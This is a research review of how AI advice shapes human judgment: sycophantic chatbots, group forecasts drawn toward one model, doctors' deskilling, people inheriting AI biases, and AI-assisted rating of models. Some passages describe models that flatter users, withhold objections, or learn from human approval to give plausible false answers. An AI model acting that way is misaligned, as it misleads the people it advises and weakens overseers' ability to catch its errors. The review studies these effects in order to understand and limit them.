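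But the AI now objects to only 45% of the doctor's wrong diagnoses, down from 90%, and the doctor can't recover the missing objections by discounting what the AI says. Users can correct for exaggerated praise more easily than for a missing diagnosis, but either way they have to know that a correction is needed. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial used a tool designed to analyse each case independently, so they had little reason to suspect that it was repeating their own diagnoses.

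The evidence for the discounting account is suggestive. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People with opposite leanings also converged more when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and stated more facts, but longer chats had no such effect. This supports the idea that people were learning from what the chatbot told them rather than just thinking for longer.

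The idea that they were adjusting for the AI's slant has less support. The main evidence is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, as they would if experience had taught them to discount flattery. But the frequent users also found the chats considerably more useful, so they may instead have trusted the AI more.

Other experiments have found that sycophancy does distort judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people received AI advice about personal conflicts where most outsiders thought they were in the wrong. In one, 804 people read an AI's response to an imagined conflict, and in another, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, those who received sycophantic replies rated themselves more in the right than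 those who received non-sycophantic ones.

Cheng and colleagues' result conflicts with Conlon and Schwardmann's less than it seems to. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI and had no group without AI. The sycophantic AI may have made people more self-righteous, or it may have left them unchanged while the other AI changed some people's minds. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people stayed closer to their first leaning with the more sycophantic of two chatbots. Even so, Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. If that similarity holds, people who take a quarrel to an ordinary chatbot come away surer of themselves than they would after talking to a franker one.

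In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used Peter Wason's 1960 reasoning task, in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. When the AI's information reflected participants' own guesses about the rule, they became more confident in those guesses without getting any closer to the actual rule. This result is harder for the discounting account to explain, because participants evidently didn't discount the information enough.

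The difference is probably due partly to what the AI left out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments still went against the user, which gave people something to learn from. Information chosen to fit a guess may include nothing to show that the guess is wrong. The subject probably matters too. People may accept an objection to their tax calculation more easily than one to their conduct in a quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann allow that sycophancy might reinforce people's choices more where their identity is at stake.

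### Converging on the truth or on the model

When two people who disagreed give closer answers after consulting the same AI, they may have moved toward the truth or only toward the AI's answer. Suppose the right answer is 50, two people first estimate 40 and 60, and an AI tells both that the answer is 80. If each moves halfway to the AI's figure, their new estimates are 60 and 70. The gap between them has halved, but their average error has risen from 10 to 15.

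Conlon and Schwardmann classify only seven of the 30 decisions in their experiment as having objectively correct answers, and the improvement in accuracy applies to those seven. For most of the others, such as how much to give a stranger or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices, nobody can say whether people's choices got better. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves in these tasks too, but people can become more confident when they are wrong, as Batista and Griffiths' participants did.

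The experiment also can't show how well people resist a chatbot's mistakes, because its accuracy results don't separate cases where the chatbot was right from cases where it was wrong. Participants stated only a direction at the start, not a figure, so nobody can calculate how much weight they put on the chatbot's advice.

The more sycophantic chatbot changed people's choices less, which might make it seem safer for a reviewer whose job is to catch an AI's errors. But it influenced them less only because it gave them less reason to change their minds, including when they were wrong. In tasks with a right answer, it stated that answer less often than the ordinary chatbot did.

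## What happens to forecasts and other group judgments when everyone consults the same AI?

When everyone in a group consults the same AI, each person's judgment can become more accurate while the group's combined judgment gets worse. A group's average is usually more accurate than most of its members because their errors offset one another. But a shared error from the AI shifts every forecast in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Experiments show that AI advice improves individual forecasts. There is less evidence that it harms group judgments, partly because few researchers have measured this.

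### Why averages beat individuals

In 1907, Francis Galton reported on a contest at a country fair in which nearly 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 1% of the right answer. This works when people guess independently and their guesses fall on both sides of the truth, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains. A short formula shows why differences between people matter:

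(error of the average)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

For the same level of individual accuracy, a group's average estimate is more accurate when the individual estimates are more spread out. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 120. They are off by 16.7 on average, but the mean of their guesses is 103.3, which is off by only 3.3. Now they all consult an AI that estimates 110, which is as accurate as the best of their guesses, and each moves halfway to its figure. Their new estimates are 95, 110 and 115. The average individual error has fallen from 16.7 to 10, but the group's mean is now 106.7, so its error has doubled to 6.7.

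People can make one another's judgments more alike without any AI. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions several times, in some cases after seeing other people's answers. The students who saw them converged and became more confident, but the group's accuracy improved little. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that people who learn each other's estimates may cluster around a wrong value, which then looks like a consensus.

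In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that whether social influence hurts a group depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and on how far influence is concentrated in a few members. When everyone consults the same AI, influence is close to fully concentrated, because the AI influences every member of the group and none of them influences it.

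### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

The largest experiment on AI and group forecasts found no consistent harm. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of commercial flights on the last day of the year. Two groups could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as they worked. The researchers told the model to follow the principles of good forecasting in one group, and to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before) in the other. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

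People's errors were 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the bad one. This was surprising because the bad assistant's own forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

Much of the bad assistant's success came from one question about the bitcoin network's hash rate, the number of calculations its computers perform each second. Many participants seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin and gave answers that were far too low. People with the bad assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

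Schoenegger and colleagues measured each group's collective accuracy using its median forecast on each question. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, and lower is better.

| | Control group | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Error of the group's median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
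| Average individual error, without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group's median, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Leaving out the bitcoin question reverses the results for the median, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about groups. As the last two rows show, without that question the bad assistant made individuals considerably more accurate but almost doubled the error of their median, just as the AI did to the three people guessing around 100. The good assistant improved both, so a shared adviser need not harm a group if its errors are small enough.

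This is only a hint, because the researchers left the question out after seeing the results, and each group's figure rests on only five or six medians. Even the control group could consult an AI model, though a weaker one that gave no forecasts, so the 24% and 28% don't measure how much AI helps compared with having none. Participants could use the assistant from the start, so how much weight they gave its advice is unknown.

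### Deferring, confirming and adding something

The effect on a group also depends on how its members use the AI's answer, which varies a great deal. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. The main analysis covered 77 people in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. Thirty-five had no AI, and 42 could use one of four language models. Each team forecast ten questions.

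Ming scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Multiplied by 100, the score is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 25 for someone who always says 50%. After the sessions, Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it.

| | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
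|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the AI's answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 3.5 |

Of the 42 participants, 33 either deferred to the AI or used it to endorse their own guess. The nine who sought endorsement were using it for a second opinion, and they would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Ming's notes describe them as using the model to firm up their reasoning rather than to challenge it, as one would expect if the model's answers leaned toward their view. The average score across all 42 works out to about 13.6, hardly better than having no AI.

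The study's summary overstates its results. The people who deferred did worse than the models, with a score almost twice the models' average, though the summary describes them as matching the model. The best nine fell slightly short of the market, which the summary reports they matched or even beat.

The pilot is too small to settle much. Nine people could come from as few as three teams, and teammates discussed the questions, so their scores aren't independent. Those who reasoned with the AI also scored far higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and might have done well with any method. The study also didn't control whether people forecast before or after the market price they were compared with, and anyone who looked up the current price would have scored close to the market. Ming presents the work as preparation for a larger trial.

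A side experiment helps to explain the middling score of those who deferred. Another 30 people used a model that asked them questions instead of giving answers. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI, so the advantage of deferring seems to have come from the model's answers and not from extra thought. 24 people who mostly pass on a model's answer add little to a group's judgment beyond what the model would contribute alone.

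### How much of the final forecast is a person's own?

Most people don't copy advice outright, and Liu and Sinchaisri estimated how much of their own view people keep. In an online game, 69 students played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The advice appeared to come from the city's own "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" like a consumer chatbot, or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the figures in advance.

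The estimated weight people put on advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. These differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers instead calculated a weight for each person and averaged them, the weight was slightly higher for the human expert (0.44) than for the personal AI (0.41) or the enterprise AI (0.38).

When students were shown advice from both AIs, their final forecast was about 35% their own first estimate, 37% the enterprise AI's and 28% the personal AI's. Their own share was the same as when they had only the enterprise AI, so the second AI's advice seems to have displaced the first's rather than the students' own judgment. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between rounds. Still, if everyone in a group weighted the advice this way, nearly two-thirds of each forecast would come from sources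 they all shared.

A small inconvenience kept many students from consulting the AI. In ten of the rounds, they had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 20% with a ten-character code and the shortest limit. Twenty of the 69 students never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. When members of a group differ this much, some of their forecasts are still made without the AI's advice.

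Liu and Sinchaisri also point out that an adviser who expects people to consult a predictable AI has a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction. They tested this kind of exaggeration by making the enterprise AI's figure too high by as much as the personal AI's was too low, or the reverse. Students' average error was 24.9 with this adjusted advice and 30.3 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment required knowing the right answer, which a real adviser wouldn't know.

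### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A group could protect itself by consulting several AIs if they made different mistakes. Spiro tested whether they do by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose answers had become known between 2019 and 2025. The models' errors had the average correlation of 0.77 mentioned earlier, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

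That conclusion is too strong because Spiro defined an error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any two forecasters' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, so the errors will be correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated.

Imagine two people who ignore the questions and pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and suppose half the events happen. The variance of each person's picks is 1/12, and the variance of the outcomes is 1/4. The outcome is the only thing their errors share, so the correlation between them is:

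(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

By this measure, three people guessing at random would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, just as the three models are.

The shared outcome limits what averaging can achieve, since averaging won't predict an event that surprised everyone. But this limit applies to any set of forecasters, human or AI, so the 0.77 correlation is poor evidence that AI models in particular share biases. For the same reason, comparing that figure with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people is unsafe unless they come from the same questions and calculation. A better test would check whether the models' forecasts still moved together when events that happened and events that didn't were analyzed separately.

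The same data contain clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that error in place. These figures may no longer hold, because the models are old and forecast from a question's title and description alone, whereas many newer systems search the news first.

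### Has AI already changed what crowds predict?

Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced Metaculus's human forecasters and found none. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro checked whether the crowd had moved toward the three models' forecasts between its last forecast before November 2022 and its first after 1 February 2023.

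The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, but that alone is weak evidence that the models influenced it. Crowds move toward the truth as news arrives, and the models' forecasts also tended to lie in that direction. After Spiro adjusted for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points toward the models, which was not statistically significant.

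This doesn't show that the forecasters stayed independent. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The later window opened two months after ChatGPT's release, which gave people little time to start using it for forecasts. Spiro also measured AI's influence using models that didn't exist when the forecasts were made, so forecasters could only have been following an earlier model that gave different answers.

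Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find deference to AI. Its crowd forecast is a median, which barely moves if a minority copies an AI. The crowd was also much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 8.4 compared with 16.1 for the best model, so good forecasters had little to gain by following the models.

People may share a model's errors without having consulted it. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's average errors in five subject areas followed nearly the same pattern as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). For instance, both overestimated the probability of technological events by 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, in which case an AI second opinion would tend to confirm them. That is plausible, but a correlation across only five subject areas is very weak evidence. The crowd and the models were also forecasting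 largely the same events, so unexpected outcomes could have produced similar errors in both.

### When deferring is best for each forecaster

Forecasters now have more reason to defer to AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters had last submitted predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation, and the institute planned a new round for the autumn. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objected that language models hadn't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it acknowledged the small sample.

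A Metaculus contest with up-to-date human forecasts had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On this scale, raising the probability given to the right answer from 50% to 61% adds roughly 20 points, while raising it from 50% to 50.1% adds roughly 0.26.

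Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, so adding more AIs made the combined forecast worse once it included many weak ones.

Few people forecast as well as these professionals, so most would improve by giving a good AI's forecast a lot of weight. But if everyone in a group does this, the group's average forecast can become less accurate. Suppose 100 people each forecast a number with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points, and an AI's typical error is 5. By the precision rule, each person should give the AI's forecast a weight of 0.8. The table shows how different weights affect one person's error and the error of the group's average. The weight of 0.65 is roughly what students in the city-manager game gave the two AIs combined.

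| Weight on the AI | One forecaster's error | Group's error, if people's own errors are unrelated | Group's error, if people's own errors correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.65 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Averaging forecasts removes nearly all of people's own errors if those errors are unrelated, but it doesn't reduce the AI's error, because that error is in everyone's forecast. When people give the AI the weight that makes their own forecast most accurate, they cut their individual errors by more than half but make the group's error four times as large.

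Real forecasters' errors overlap, and the last column allows for this. In that case the AI helps the group as well, because it adds information that people's shared errors had obscured. But the group's error would be lowest, at 3.4, if people gave the AI a weight of about 0.45, and individuals who want to be as accurate as possible will give it much more weight than that. The calculation also assumes that the AI doesn't share people's common errors. The group gains less if the AI learned those errors from human writing.

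A forecaster in this example whose ranking or pay depends on personal accuracy has every reason to use the AI heavily, but this leaves the group's average less accurate than it could be. The group would do better if its members forecast alone and somebody then combined their average with the AI's forecast once, which would give an error of about 1.0 in the first case and 3.4 in the second.

The damage is also hard to see from the forecasts themselves. If everyone gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.8 and people's own errors are unrelated, the effective number of independent forecasters falls from 100 to about 1.2. The 100 forecasts differ from their average by only about 2 points, while that average is typically 4 points from the truth. Someone who saw such close agreement might reasonably conclude that the answer was well established.

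### Four reviewers and one critique

A small study of scientific peer review found the same kind of narrow agreement. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) used a paper that a leading AI conference had rejected in 2025. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8, where 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 means accept. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.1 write a detailed critique without a rating, then gave the critique to four new people with backgrounds in machine learning or AI security, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

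Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings near the borderline, because it listed many strengths and many weaknesses. This is unconfirmed because the study involved only one paper and four people, and no comparable group rated the paper without the critique. The original reviewers had also seen the authors' replies before settling on their ratings. Only two of the new reviewers opened the paper, so the other two were in effect rating the AI's description of it. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved the quality of their work.

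The four reviewers could not have simply adopted the AI's rating, because they never saw one, and when the researchers asked the model what rating its critique supported, it gave an 8. But all four saw the same AI-selected strengths and weaknesses, which may have been enough to bring their ratings together. Without a correct rating to compare against, we can't tell whether their average of 5.25 is better than the original 5.75. But an editor who saw only their ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6 would not know that one of the original experts wanted to reject the paper and another thought it was good, which is a reason to look more closely.

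## Does the ability to judge unaided survive long use of AI?

People who use an AI repeatedly learn from its answers, which can make their unaided judgment better or worse depending on what they learn. This matters for any safeguard in which reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer, because it works only if their unaided judgment stays good. Most of the evidence comes from single-session experiments, and the few studies of working doctors have conflicting results.

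AI use could weaken unaided judgment in three ways. Experienced people could lose a skill, which researchers call deskilling. Beginners could fail to acquire it, because the AI solves the problems they would have learned from. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition", while Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, uses the more common term "never-skilling". People could also absorb the AI's mistakes and keep making them without it. This would damage oversight the most, because their errors would match the AI's.

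### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the live video. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

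Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

But other factors may also have contributed to the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as we would expect if those high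 rates were partly luck. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

The results for colonoscopies with the AI give another reason to doubt a loss of skill. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though the difference was not significant. In earlier trials, this kind of AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. A loss of skill could explain the low figure only if it outweighed the AI's help, whereas a change in the patients would lower detection both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the AI's benefit because using it had made doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies in the comparison group.

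If AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less able. They had 28 years of experience on average, and skill built over that long would be unlikely to fade in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Lost attention should be easier to restore than lost skill, but either loss makes a doctor a less reliable reviewer.

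### The Norwegian follow-up

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
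|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their starting rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Their confidence interval rules out a fall as large as Budzyń and colleagues' best estimate, but not one of about 5 points.

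The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect seen in Poland could be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no benefit from the AI, and may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps. In Poland, doctors found as many advanced adenomas after the AI was introduced as before, so any extra misses were probably among the less dangerous growths.

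The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. More than a year passed between their first and last phases, and they should have improved in that time anyway, so a flat result could hide some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

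*Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the medical literature and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The claim that AI makes doctors lose their skills therefore rests on a single before-and-after comparison, whose result has several other possible explanations.

### Beginners who learned from an AI

Beginners can learn to make better diagnoses on their own by using an AI. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital who had never diagnosed lung cancer from scans. The students attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether growths on 30 chest scans were cancerous. Half of the growths were cancerous. The AI highlighted each growth, listed features such as its size and density,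 and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

In the first experiment, 336 students had the AI's input in the training workshop, during the 30 practice cases, in both or in neither. In the second, 240 students had no AI, had it for the first 15 practice cases only, or had a reduced version in training that left out the list of features. The results below are for the last 15 scans, which everyone in the second experiment diagnosed alone.

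| AI input | One student | Three students | Three students, if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| None | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| In training only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| In practice only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| In both | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| *Second experiment, unaided scans* | | | |
| None | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| In training only, reduced | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| In the first 15 practice cases | 88% | 93% | 96% |

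Students who had used the AI for 15 scans were 10 points more accurate on the next 15 than students who had worked alone throughout. They found more of the cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Training with the AI had a smaller effect. In the first experiment, students who had the AI only in training were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they found was about 5 percentage points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

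Training with the AI also seemed to help students judge when to follow it. Students who had trained with it followed its correct advice 84% of the time, compared with 77% for those who saw it only in practice. The two groups rejected its wrong advice about equally often, 65% and 67% of the time respectively. Each scan had only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice meant giving the right answer. The rejection rates are close to the 68% accuracy of students without AI, although the five scans that the AI got wrong may have been harder than average.

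### What a second or third student adds

The last two columns of the table show how much the students' errors overlapped. He and colleagues put students into random groups of three and took the majority answer, which is equivalent to asking a third person whenever the first two disagree. If three people are each right with probability p and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with this probability:

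p² × (3 − 2p)

With individual accuracy at 68%, the calculated group accuracy is 76%, but the real groups without AI reached only 70%. Extra opinions therefore added 2 of a possible 8 percentage points. Among students who had the AI in practice, extra opinions added 8 of a possible 10 points.

This is surprising, because a shared adviser ought to make errors more alike. The explanation may be that the students already shared a mistake. Without AI, the groups of three called 42% of the harmless growths cancerous, compared with 13% when the students could see the AI's input. The AI corrected this error, and the students rejected about two-thirds of its wrong answers, so it did not replace the error with new ones. He and colleagues suggest instead that working with the AI helps people develop their own rules for diagnosis.

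The same benefit did not appear when students had the AI only in training. For these students, extra opinions added 2 of a possible 9 points in the first experiment and 4 of a possible 10 in the second, about the same shares as without AI. Perhaps students who all study the same ten annotated cases learn to miss the same things. Students who had practised with the AI did better on the unaided scans, gaining 5 of a possible 8 points.

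These results cover beginners and one AI, and the unaided scans came right after the aided ones. No group practised with corrections from a teacher, which might have worked as well or better. The groups of three compare students with one another, so they don't show whether the students had become more likely to share the AI's errors.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

Other experiments have found that people go on making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed people pictures of supposed tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. The majority colour determined whether the patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

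In an experiment with 199 people, those using the AI misjudged 35% of these samples, compared with 6% of those working without it. When the first group then worked alone, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never used the AI. They also leaned toward the AI's wrong answer on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never judged. This suggests they had learned a new rule, since inattention would not push their answers in one direction.

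Doing the task alone beforehand did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In another experiment, one group misjudged only 7% of the critical samples when working alone, then 37% when working with the AI. The other group started with the AI and misjudged 37%, then still misjudged 33% when working without it. About four in five participants in this experiment said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

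The same researchers have since replicated the effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning would help. Its third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had the AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples on which the AI was always wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase, everyone alone |
|---|---|---|
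| AI in the first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI in the first phase, warned that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made almost no difference while people had the AI. It may have helped afterwards, but the 15% did not differ significantly from either the 24% or the 6%. An earlier experiment with 198 people gave better evidence for warnings, as those who had read one made fewer of these mistakes overall.

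In these studies, people saw the AI's answer along with the sample. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar effect with a true AI second opinion. Participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Models can exaggerate a bias like this because, when the examples are inconsistent, guessing the more common answer is an easy way to be right more often. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time.

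Fifty new people then judged each set, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Their *first* answers drifted toward the network's bias, from 50% "sad" before they saw any of its answers to 61% by the last block of trials, because its answers to earlier sets had influenced them. First answers did not drift among people with human partners, who were less biased than the network.

In a second task, participants estimated what share of the dots in a cloud was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own first estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them about equally.

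All of this evidence comes from simple tasks that most participants had only just learned and did without being told as they went which answers were right. Experienced doctors have more knowledge to help them recognize an AI's errors. Still, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally picked up its criteria.

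### When AI teaches and when it erodes

AI seems to teach best when it is more accurate than its users and they still have to reach their own conclusions. The lung cancer experiments are good evidence that people can learn this way, at least beginners over a short time. Cottingham quotes Laurah Turner, who works on AI in medical education, as saying that AI causes deskilling when it replaces mental effort and may build skill when it requires that effort. The lung cancer results fit this view, but He and colleagues didn't vary how much effort the students had to make. They cite a high school mathematics experiment in which generative AI, which can simply supply answers, harmed learning.

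Two research groups have found in randomised experiments that people absorb an AI's biases, so the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that people lose skills. It is unknown how long the absorbed biases last or how much they affect professionals.

A reviewer could learn from a good AI and absorb its biases at the same time, although no experiment has yet shown this. The reviewer in the earlier worked example is right on 80% of cases alone and checks an AI that is right on 90%. Suppose that after a year of use the reviewer, working alone, is right on 88% of the cases the AI gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong. The reviewer's unaided accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, but the unaided catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. An ordinary test of unaided skill would show only the improvement. To detect the decline, an employer would have to test reviewers on cases the AI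 is known to get wrong.

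## Can people check an AI's work with an AI's help?

AI companies pay people to judge their models' output, and these raters increasingly get help from an AI. Some kinds of help can make their ratings more accurate. But most kinds that researchers have tested did little to improve ratings on answers the AI got wrong, and some made raters worse at catching those errors.

Developers use human ratings to train and test models. Training on people's approval can make a model sycophantic, and if raters approve false answers that sound right, the training will also teach the model to give more of them. If the same raters then test the model, it will appear to do well. Companies also use AI systems as raters, but they still need people to provide ratings for training those systems and to check how well they work.

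Rating gets harder as models take on work that few people could do themselves, such as a long legal analysis. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help people supervise systems whose work they couldn't reliably judge unaided. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, use Google DeepMind's term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean checking more answers. Most of this research is still experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

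AI help can lead the people supervising a model to accept its errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 factual sentences, 100 of them false. Raters working alone spot 60 of the false ones and approve everything else, so they put the model's accuracy at 94%. With help from an AI that has the same misconceptions as the model, they spot only 30, and the measured accuracy rises to 97% although the model hasn't changed. If the ratings are also used for training, they reward the model for 70 false sentences instead of 40.

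### Grading a model against its own suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 people. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants labelled each excerpt with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

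Without help, these majorities chose 40% of the themes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. When other participants could see GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the software displayed them. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident.

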